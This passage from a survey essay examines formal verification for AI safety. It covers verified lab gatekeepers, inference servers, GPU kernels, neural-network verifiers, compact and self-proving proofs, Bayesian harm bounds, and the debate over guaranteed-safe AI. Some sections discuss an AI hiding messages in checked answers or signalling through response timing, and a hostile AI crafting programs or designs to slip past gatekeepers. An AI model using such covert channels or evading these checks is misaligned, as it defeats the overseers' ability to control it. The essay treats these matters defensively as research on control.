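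For well-understood reactions, a simulation can find the safe limit before the experiment. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratory safety, describes a case in which an AI planned to add an ingredient all at once. A simulation predicted a dangerous rise in temperature, so the software rejected the plan, and the AI proposed adding the ingredient over 30 minutes instead. For new reactions, the framework suggests assuming the worst case for heat release until someone has measured it. This is sensible, but it places the tightest restrictions on experiments that might lead to discoveries.

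*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that tests plans in a simulated laboratory and rejects combinations of materials that a compatibility table marks as hazardous. This check has a similar limit, because the table can include only combinations that people already know about.

The software can also have a wrong record of what is in the flask. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended substance. The instrument identified substances by mass, so the software recorded a success and continued to the next steps, which produced a useless mixture. Nobody was hurt, and the instrument had worked correctly. A second type of measurement would have distinguished the two substances.

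### Proofs about parts of a laboratory

BioScript, a programming language for chips that move tiny amounts of liquid, offers the nearest thing to a laboratory proof, and *AEGIS* calls it the closest precedent from formal methods. It assigns chemicals to reactivity groups and rejects any program that might bring incompatible groups together. It checks every path through the program before the experiment starts. The guarantee still depends on the table of groups being correct, the bottles being labeled correctly and the liquids going where the program sends them.

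In *Experimental Biological Protocols with Formal Semantics* (2017), Abate, Cardelli and colleagues model both the biochemistry and the liquid-handling steps in one formal language. Software can then verify properties of the whole experiment, provided the biochemical model is right.

Larger laboratories have made less progress toward a formal guarantee. *Safe-SDL* sets out the mathematics for one, using barrier functions like those on the VISTA jet, but acknowledges that the verified parts of such systems are typically a small fraction of the code. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI-run laboratory that won't start if, for instance, the robot has no vials. Its developers check these safeguards with automated tests, which is good engineering but doesn't prove that the safeguards always work. Zhang and colleagues have yet to collect safety statistics on real hardware. They rely on other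 controls and human approval to handle unknown reactions, and put safety certification outside the scope of their design.

These laboratories use rules that have been checked, but none has shown that its rules, sensors and chemical models together keep the risk to people below a stated level.

### A proof before each strand of DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers, machines that assemble DNA to order, to run only when they receive a proof of safety. But they don't say what makes an order safe, and the value of the proof depends on that definition. It could be any of these:

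| Specification | What the check needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An authorised body has approved the order | A valid digital signature | Whether the approval was wise |
| The sequence does not resemble any on a list of dangerous ones | The list and an exact definition of "resemble" | Dangerous sequences that are not on the list |
| The product cannot harm anyone | A model of its biological effects, and of who will have it and what they will do | Nothing, if the model is right |

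Nobody knows how to write the last specification, yet Tegmark and Omohundro expect something close to it from AI systems that design biological molecules. The designs would have to be "provably safe for humans". They compare their plan to drug regulation, in which a company must prove to experts that its product meets safety standards. But regulators rely on clinical trials rather than mathematical proof, because nobody can calculate everything a new drug will do in the human body.

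Even the easier specifications require a machine that nobody can bypass. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys or, in some cases, destroy dangerous materials. They acknowledge that an attacker might set off these defences to disable machines. They also list trustworthy sensors as an open problem, since someone could feed a camera false images. They propose checking several sensors against one another.

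Engineers could start with the approval rule. The HACMS researchers proved a similar property for their quadcopter, which ignores any command without valid credentials. People would still have to make the biological judgement, but a proof could ensure that the machine's software never starts an order without their approval.

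## How far do proofs reach into AI systems themselves?

The gatekeepers for laboratories, aircraft and power grids are designed to allow for any output from an AI system, without examining how it works inside. Proofs about the system's internals are much less advanced. Engineers can prove properties of some of the ordinary software that runs a model, and of fairly small trained networks, but nobody has published a proof of a useful safety property of a large language model's behaviour.

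### The software that runs a model

A trained language model is a file of numbers called weights. Running it takes a lot of ordinary software. An inference server processes requests from many customers in batches. A compiler translates the model's mathematics into GPU kernels, small programs that run thousands of threads at once on the chips most models use. People know what this software is supposed to do, even if the weights are incomprehensible, so they can specify it in much the same way as the open-source libraries that Claude verified.

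ARIA has not announced the teams for its 2026 cybersecurity call, but *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the funded projects. Keystone, a collaboration that includes Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to build an inference server with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Businesses and governments now depend on such servers, so an attacker who could crash one, or read the requests of another customer on the same GPU, could do serious damage.

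A specification for keeping customers' data separate might require that Bob's answer be the same whatever Alice sends. Suppose the server stores data about each conversation in GPU memory, and a bookkeeping error assigns Bob's conversation a block of memory that still holds Alice's data. His answer may then contain parts of her conversation, which violates the specification.

Many ordinary servers would violate this specification even without such a bug. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A server may add numbers in a different order when it has more requests to process, so Bob's traffic can slightly change Alice's answer. The engineers must either keep the order constant, which slows the server somewhat,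 or write a weaker specification that allows harmless differences but still rules out leaks.

Several AI companies offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep the contents of requests. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that customers have no evidence that the software works this way. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests that were not supposed to be kept. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. Kang proposes a formally verified server. Customers would also need proof that the provider is running the verified program, which a theorem about the program can't establish.

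### Programs for chips

GPU kernels are harder to verify than the server. Thousands of threads share memory, and their timing varies between runs. Suppose one thread adds 3 to a total of 10 while another adds 4. If both read the 10 before either writes its result, the total becomes 13 or 14 instead of 17. A test may run the kernel a thousand times without triggering this error.

AI agents now write kernels faster than people can review them. The usual check is to run the new kernel and a trusted one on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *RESOLVE* (2026) calls direct verification of optimised production kernels impractical, because chips and their programming models change faster than anyone can describe them formally. It instead uses tests to look for results that vary with thread timing and to link the optimised kernel to a simpler version that is easier to reason about. A formal proof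 then shows that the simpler version computes the right function. This is stronger than testing alone, but the link between the proof and the program on the chip still relies on tests.

Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (2026) that the start-up SF-Tensor is writing a formal description in Lean of PTX, the low-level language for Nvidia's chips, to prove GPU kernels correct. He also reports that Theorem and Anthropic proved isolation properties of a sandbox, an enclosure for programs that an AI agent runs, which they built on xv6, a small operating system for teaching. This work is closer to AI safety than most verified software because companies rely on sandboxes to contain agents, though few would run their agents on a teaching system.

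A June 2026 study by RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the study in a sentence. A RAND report from August, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proposes a data centre that could protect a model from the most capable governments. The design would divide the system into strictly separate parts, connect some with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and use formally verified protocols for communication between the parts.

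Specialists consider this kind of security important but difficult. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated research areas in AI reliability and security, from a list of 105, for importance and tractability. Protecting model weights, securing the supply chain, controlling access and confidential computing (which shields data from the machine's own operator) all scored high on importance and low on tractability. The specialists were more optimistic about tests for dangerous capabilities, which made up six of the ten top-ranked approaches. The institute recommended such tests for funders who want results within two years for under $10 million.

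Each specialist rated only some of the areas, so each score comes from fewer than 53 people. The survey also predates the large AI-written software proofs of autumn 2026, which may have made parts of this work easier. The ratings are still a reason not to assume that verified infrastructure will arrive soon. Even then, a proof about a server's code would not stop an employee from copying the weights.

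Progress on infrastructure is fairly easy to measure by listing the components in a production system, counting those with proofs, and having an independent red team try to break them. ARIA's eight-week cycles should produce that kind of record for Keystone. The count should include only software that companies use, because including a verified sandbox on a teaching system would overstate progress.

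Even a perfectly verified server will faithfully deliver a harmful answer.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

To prove something about a trained network, researchers need to know what it can output over a range of inputs. The standard technique, bound propagation, starts with limits on the inputs and works out limits on each neuron in turn until it reaches the output.

Here is a network with one input, x, and two neurons:

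```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, -x)
y = 1.5 - a - b
```

The function max(0, …), called a ReLU, is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the specification requires y to be positive.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the intervals allow a + b to be as high as 2 and y as low as −0.5. The method therefore fails to prove the specification, even though it is true. Separate intervals don't capture that a and b can't both be 1, because one requires x = 1 and the other requires x = −1.

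A better method bounds a and b in terms of x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of a never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so a ≤ (1 + x)/2. Similarly, b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x and gives a + b ≤ 1. The output y is therefore at least 0.5, and the specification holds.

The remaining method is to split the problem. If x is 0 or more, b is 0 and a is at most 1. If x is below 0, a is 0 and b is at most 1. Simple intervals now suffice in each half.

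| Method | Largest possible a + b | Smallest possible y | Proves y > 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | −0.5 | No |
| Straight-line bounds | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Intervals after splitting at 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Straight-line bounds happen to be exact here. In a network with many layers, each layer adds some slack and the next one multiplies it, until the bounds are too wide to prove anything. Splitting removes the slack, but every neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so thirty such neurons can produce about a billion cases. The best verifiers combine the two methods, splitting only where the straight-line bounds are too loose.

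### What the 2026 competition measured

Developers of these verifiers have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, for thirteen tools. Within each problem's time limit, a tool had to prove that a network had a given property or find an input that violated it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

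The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. These are five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | Classifies images with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
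| CIFAR-100 | Classifies images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

The largest figure makes verifiers look closer to modern AI than they are. Language models are transformers, a type of network in which parts multiply each other's outputs, making tight bounds harder to find. The networks in the vision-transformer benchmark are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16. The biggest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Some of the verifiers' developers have begun work on GPT-style models.

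Besides size, another obstacle is defining what to prove. Many of the properties concern local robustness, meaning that a network's answer stays the same when an input changes slightly. For an image, a small change in every pixel is easy to define and often invisible, but sentences have no obvious equivalent. The safeNLP networks receive 30 numbers that summarise a sentence. A verifier can cover every point in a region around those numbers, but most of those points may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. And nobody has a numerical definition of "gives no dangerous advice" that could go in the specification.

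Verification also gets harder as networks improve in other ways. One benchmark uses classifiers trained to be easy to verify. While preparing it, its developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each image. The third column of the table shows the share of images the network classified correctly, and the fourth shows the share for which a proof established that no permitted change would make the network misclassify the image. Colour values run from 0 to 255.

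| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct for every permitted change | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

In the first two rows, widening the network made it slightly more accurate but more than doubled the number of unanswered questions. The developer warns that better training will have limited practical value if the resulting guarantees are too hard to establish.

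### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the thirteen tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a required counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, did so 955 times because of a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 such results, and the winner had one.

A tool that reports that a property fails must supply an input that violates the property, which anyone can check by running the network on it, but a tool that reports that a property holds usually supplies nothing to check. The organisers learn that such an answer is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample, so there may be more errors than they know of. Unlike a proof in Lean, these results therefore depend on trusting the program that found them. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate checker can verify.

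Rounding causes trouble here too. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted inputs, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to stay exactly within the limits. A counterexample that works only if the output is allowed a tiny tolerance still earns points, but it can't be used to mark another tool's proof wrong.

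The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors and solved only 56 fewer problems than the winner. Its two developers, one of whom co-wrote the competition report, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while established teams had worked on their tools for years. AI can evidently speed up building verifiers, though Vibecheck relies on already published methods.

VNN-COMP is the best measure in this part of the field, but it tracks progress over time poorly. Participants vote on which benchmarks to include, the set changes from year to year, and scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark. Some problems are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, solved 46 percent of the main track. Ladner and colleagues suggest keeping some benchmarks fixed to track progress between years. Until that happens, the percentage solved matters less than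 which networks and properties a verifier can handle.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Unlike bound propagation, compact proofs require someone to understand how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list.

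If the list has four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this method is infeasible for larger problems. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network has learned to pay most attention to the largest number.

In a transformer, each number gets a score s, and its share of the attention is proportional to eˢ. Suppose researchers check that every number scores at least 5 more than the number just below it. The largest number in a list then gets at least this share:

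*1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.98*

That takes 63 comparisons instead of 16.8 million runs. If the largest number appears twice, its copies together get even more attention. The researchers would still have to show that 98 percent of the attention is enough to produce the right output. This example simplifies the real network, where the scores also depend on which number comes last in the list.

In a real network, two neighbouring numbers might have a gap of only 0.5. The proof may then fail for lists that contain both, even though the network usually gets them right. When that happens, the proved accuracy is lower than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

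This gives interpretability research a test of whether an explanation is any good, which it often lacks. An explanation that sounds right but is wrong will not produce a short proof with a tight bound. The main difficulty was small errors with no pattern. The explanation left them out, but the proof had to allow for the worst case of each one, and together these worst cases quickly loosened the bound. A large model would have vastly more of these errors.

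A follow-up by some of the same researchers explained part of a small network that does modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Two of them, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, have since contributed to Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries. Researchers can already judge compact proofs by their length and by the gap between proved and true accuracy, but they don't have a result for a network that anyone uses.

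### Models that prove their own answers

Another approach is to train a model to supply a proof with each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call such a model self-proving. They trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both.

For 30 and 42, the model should answer 6 and add two more numbers, 3 and −2. The verifier makes two checks:

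- 6 divides both 30 and 42.
- 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

The first check shows that 6 is a common divisor. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which equals 6, so the second check shows that no common divisor is larger than 6. A wrong answer cannot pass both checks, whatever model produced it.

An ordinary version of the transformer almost always found the right divisor but could not prove it was correct. After training on examples of successful proofs, the model proved its answer 60 percent of the time. When the examples also included the intermediate steps of the calculation, this rose to 96 percent. The verifier rejects the remaining 4 percent, including any correct answers with faulty proofs.

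The guarantee covers each accepted answer but not the model. The verifier checks each answer, and training makes the model better at passing that check with correct answers. The method applies only where someone has defined a correct answer and a way to check it. Amit and colleagues let the verifier ask the model a series of questions, which extends the method to problems where a single short proof isn't enough, but it doesn't help with questions like whether a business plan will hurt someone. Where the method applies, the share of answers that pass is a very good measure of performance.

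AI agents that write Lean proofs do something similar to self-proving models, but on a much larger scale. The agents get several attempts and error messages, whereas a self-proving model learns to satisfy one particular verifier.

### Bounding the chance of harm

Bengio wants a guarantee for questions that have no such checker. He and several colleagues proposed in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) that a guardrail should consider many theories of how the world works and use the most pessimistic one that is still plausible.

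Suppose an AI system proposes heating an unfamiliar material, and the guardrail has three theories about it. Each started with a probability of at least 0.1, and experiments have since changed those probabilities:

| Theory | Probability now | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The material is stable | 0.95 | 0.01% |
| It is slightly unstable | 0.0495 | 2% |
| It is explosive | 0.0005 | 90% |

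The average chance of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, is about 0.15 percent. But only one theory is true, and if it is the second, the real risk is 13 times higher.

The guarantee relies on the fact that misleading evidence is unlikely to push a true theory's probability down very far. If the true theory starts with probability p, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ × p is at most δ. (The reason resembles the supermartingale certificates for random events, in that p divided by the true theory's current probability never rises on average.) With p at least 0.1 and δ set at 0.01, the true theory's probability has at least a 99 percent chance of never dropping below 0.001. The guardrail can therefore discard the third theory and report a risk of at most 2 percent, with 99 percent confidence.

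If someone asks for 99.9 percent confidence, the cut-off drops to 0.0001, which brings the explosive theory back in and raises the bound to 90 percent. The bound reflects the method's uncertainty, but a guardrail that has to consider every slightly plausible disaster may forbid nearly everything.

It also assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the computer can calculate the probabilities correctly. Neither assumption is realistic in the open world, where the list would be endless and a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities. LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded in 2025, is working on the problem of estimation. The theory in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is meant to justify relying on such estimates, but nobody has yet used it to certify a bound for a particular large model.

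Of all the approaches aimed at trained models, this one comes closest to the goal of guaranteed-safe AI, but it has the weakest measure of success. Predictions about common events are easy to score against what happened. Rare disasters matter most here, but there are too few of them to score predictions against. Simulations can supply more cases, but they test the guardrail only against harms that their designers thought of.

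### Why no checker can judge every program

Mathematics also sets a limit that better tools can't remove. Suppose someone has a checker that can read any program and always correctly answers whether it will ever do something forbidden, such as opening a safe. Then someone else can write this program:

```
contrary():
    if checker(contrary) = "never opens the safe": open the safe
    otherwise: stop
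```

The program opens the safe if the checker's answer is that it never will, and stops without touching the safe if the answer is that it will. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker exists. Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936 to show that no procedure can decide whether every program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs share or none do.

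In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies these ideas to a gatekeeper for programs written by AI agents. The gatekeeper receives certificates and can search for one without a time limit, but it accepts or rejects a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether such evidence exists for every program that follows a rule, and whether it exists for every program that breaks it.

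| Rule | Evidence for every program that breaks it? | Evidence for every program that follows it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

The first rule is the easiest. A recording of the safe opening proves a violation, but a thousand uneventful steps don't prove that the safe will stay closed on the next one. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers and opens the safe if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled since it was posed in 1742.

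The second rule resembles the requirement that Alice's answer not depend on Bob's request. A leak can be hard to confirm because one report may stop where the other continues, and an observer can't tell a program that has stopped from one that is slow.

A program's behavior within a time limit is always decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, so checking a program's first year of operation might take about a year.

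In a related proof, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) extended the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI systems. It presented the result as a reason to secure them by continuous monitoring and updating. This approach is compatible with provable safety, since Ammann's design for systems in operation also includes a monitor.

### Choosing programs that can be proved safe

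Proponents of provable safety have a good reply to these theorems. A gatekeeper doesn't need to judge every program. It can refuse any program that arrives without a proof, including some that are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to design systems so that their safety can be proved, as with the switch on the water tank, rather than take an arbitrary system and try to discover whether it is safe.

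Pérez-Acle agrees that gatekeeping isn't hopeless. If the rules divide programs into those the gatekeeper must admit, those it must refuse and those it may treat either way, the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes all of the first group and none of the second. Such a list exists if a company promises to run every program that comes with a valid safety proof, and nothing else. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the theoretical obstacle rarely appeared, because it requires a program designed to cause trouble. A hostile AI could design one, but under this policy the gatekeeper would refuse it.

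The theorems don't directly apply to one pass through a neural network either. A pass always ends after a fixed number of steps, so a computer could in principle answer questions about the network's output over a finite range of inputs, but doing so can take too long. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Undecidability returns when the network becomes an agent that can write notes, call tools and run without a time limit, because such an agent can carry out any computation.

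Another advantage of designing for proof is that a proof of the right specification can rule out whole classes of subversion without anyone predicting the particular method, as *subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues. This matters if an AI system can invent attacks that people wouldn't think of.

The impossibility theorems don't measure how much is lost when the gatekeeper has to reject useful systems, but experiments can, by comparing a system built to be provable with the best ordinary one on the same task. An early result from the certified image classifiers is discouraging. The better of the two networks trained to tolerate changes of 2 colour steps correctly classified 85 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary classifiers have long exceeded 95 percent. No comparable figure exists for a language model because nobody has yet built a provable one.

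## Do successes in bounded domains show that general AI could be guaranteed safe?

Successes in bounded domains do not on their own show that general AI could be guaranteed safe. Nearly all of them so far left out the two hardest parts of the general case: modelling people and institutions that follow no written rules, and excluding harms that nobody has thought to list.

Proponents and sceptics have argued about this gap since 2024. Dickson made the most detailed sceptical case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, made a shorter one in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann answered both critiques in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and Omohundro replied to each in online discussions.

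### The sceptics' case

Dickson accepts that formal verification works for software, but he objects that a proof concerns symbols, which somebody still has to connect to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the descent or a short circuit in the computer. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk. If the causes of failure are additive, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 to 40 percent.

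Dickson makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Companies have invested heavily in them and lives depend on them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Such a proof would be so valuable that he would expect to see examples already if it were practical.

Biology looks harder still. He argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the data to start a whole-body simulation. A team at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to store a map of a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

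A safety guarantee also requires someone to define harm. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must never misinform. Like a genuine photograph shown out of context, an accurate answer can mislead people, and the chatbot's developer can't know who will repeat it or where.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that a language model's weights are far too complicated to reason about formally. The framework of world model, specification and verifier avoids reasoning about the weights, but he thinks it has only moved the difficulty "around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers list the threats they worry about and examine each one directly.

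Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but replies that guaranteed-safe AI does not try to prove anything about them. She claims that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will definitely succeed or that it would remove every risk from AI.

### Models that are right without being exact

Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the true temperature is 20 or 45. A proof needs what specialists call a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do, even if it also allows much that the system never does.

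Suppose a hospital wants a delivery robot that never touches anyone while it is moving. The robot travels at 1 metre a second and can stop within half a second. In the world model, people can walk in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. While the robot brakes, it moves at most 0.5 metres and a person moves at most 1.5 metres. If it brakes whenever someone comes within 2 metres, it will have stopped by the time they can reach it. We can prove this without knowing where people want to go or having any data about their brains.

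This is a good answer to Dickson's demand for complete simulations and complete data. Omohundro gives an even simpler case, a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring. Its total energy E never changes, so its distance from the resting point can never exceed √(2E/k), where k is the spring's stiffness. That bound holds forever, and deriving it doesn't require simulating the motion. A critic replied that minds built from neural networks are unlikely to have such convenient laws.

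Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. She argues that researchers could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she says that the larger system she builds on it is beyond current capabilities. The check would cover only infection, and Dickson had pointed out that a sequence could do harm in other ways.

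Cautious assumptions can make a system less useful. Because hospital staff sometimes run, the robot's model might allow for people moving at 10 metres a second. The robot would then have to brake whenever anyone was within 5.5 metres, and it would hardly move in a busy corridor. For some systems, there may be no bound that is both true and tight enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible "risible".

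He is wrong about some machines, such as the VISTA jet, whose filter kept it within its altitude limits even though the flight model left out the wind. But nobody has shown that he is wrong about people and institutions, and Ammann concedes much of the point. She thinks the approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but is much less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots.

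### Could a safe answer hide a message?

Critics also worried that a very capable AI could hide something dangerous in an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring two proofs, one that the answer is correct and one that no other answer is correct. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice could convey about ten bits.

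One commenter turned this into a crude model of human psychology, which assumes that fewer than N bits can't manipulate a person and therefore limits how many times people may consult the AI. But nobody knows a safe value of N, and the AI might also signal through how long it takes to answer. Another critic asked what share of economically valuable work has a unique, provable answer. A warehouse schedule might have millions of acceptable versions, and a business plan has no formal definition of correctness. Where uniqueness is impractical, Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits, which allows more tasks but weakens the protection.

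### Which harms does the specification exclude?

Ammann thinks a specification need not capture everything people value. It can define the states a system must avoid in one setting, while a separate requirement describes the task. If a reliable backup is available, the verifier only has to show that the system stays in states from which the backup can recover it. She adds that anyone can read and criticise an explicit specification, whereas it is hard to tell how a list of written principles will affect a trained model.

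The hospital robot shows both the value of this and its limits. The rule "Never touch anyone while moving" is clear, and the robot can meet it, but a robot that stops in front of a fire exit also meets it. Adding a rule about exits would still leave the robot free to block a lift door. Ammann suggests using AI to search for such gaps by working out surprising consequences of the rules. That should help, though no search can show that the list of harms is complete.

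A critic of Omohundro's proposals pointed out that proving a program does its job whatever anyone sends it is hard but possible, while proving it never damages anything else requires knowing how everything else can break. For example, an ordinary series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a distant database that no specification of the program mentions. Most verified software, including Signal's encryption, is proven to protect itself or its users, whereas a safety guarantee for a general AI would have to protect the rest of the world from the AI.

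The dispute about DNA machines was also about the specification. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had proposed that a biosafety board, not an automatic judge of safety, approve a list of sequences. A gatekeeper would ensure that the machine made only those. Another reader likewise accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, since the proposals included narrower goals such as machines that can't make certain listed pathogens.

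That defence works for the machines but leaves the board to judge the biology, which is probably right for now. But Tegmark and Omohundro had also asked for AI-designed molecules to be "provably safe for humans", so Dickson didn't invent the larger ambition.

### Rules for bridges, and parts that fit together

Omohundro answered Dickson's doubts about the physical world by saying that people already build millions of reliable bridges. Engineers have written rules for doing so, along with equations and tables of material strengths. Someone could express these rules in Lean and require any AI that designs a bridge to prove that its design follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer.

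A critic answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and still has a fatal weakness. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and he wants stronger models that include whatever a given class of attackers could do. Checkable rules are therefore a good way to make an AI apply what engineers know, but they offer little protection where the AI knows more than the engineers.

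Many failures also happen after the design is finished. Discussing the ship that lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, one commenter pointed out that managers remove safety features, builders cut corners and crews ignore manuals. Omohundro would use tamper-proof records to prove the origin and maintenance history of parts. This would make negligence easier to detect, but it goes well beyond proving that a design is sound.

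Ammann expects breadth to come from many narrow applications, which the same process could produce. Proofs can also build on each other through assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, each with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a year. The chance that at least one fails that year is then at most 1 percent, even if the failures are correlated.

This sum covers only the failures that somebody specified for each part. Generators, for example, disconnect when the grid's frequency falls too low, because continuing to run could damage them. This protects each generator, but every disconnection worsens the power shortage for the rest, and the grid may collapse. Engineers who anticipate this can write a requirement for the whole grid and prove that the parts together meet it. For an AI acting across the open world, the difficulty is knowing what to require of the whole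 system.

Even chip makers, who have strong reasons to avoid errors, usually prove only selected blocks correct, such as the division circuit, and test the complete chip with random simulations. Omohundro expects AI provers to extend proofs to much larger designs. The software results of autumn 2026 make this seem likely, at least for digital logic.

### Have later results settled anything?

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but would not help much with modelling and specification until it became superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up all three soon. AI has since become extremely good at proofs, as both thought it might. It also wrote better specifications than people for the small programs in CLEVER. Neither result tests whether AI can help write a trustworthy model of a hospital or an economy, so their main disagreement remains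 unresolved.

Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. Ammann would attach the certificate to the machine cryptographically and use tamper-resistant hardware. She accepts that people must then be able to trust the hardware.

Hatfield-Dodds found Ammann's reply frustrating. He wrote that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when the question is whether guarantees are feasible, but to powerful AI in general when the question is why they matter. He acknowledged that different people often make these two arguments.

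Ammann's position is more consistent than this suggests. She wants to use certain AI systems behind gatekeepers, in well-understood domains. These systems are too dangerous for people to deal with directly but can't discover new physics by calculation alone. They may be very general even though the setting is narrow. But this protects people only from AI systems that somebody keeps behind a gatekeeper, and ARIA changed direction partly because it no longer expected developers to do that with the most dangerous ones.

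Hatfield-Dodds thought planning for a monitor was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. A monitor still has a purpose if the guarantee is conditional on the world model being right, because it checks whether that condition holds. His remark does apply to anyone who claims guaranteed safety without the condition.

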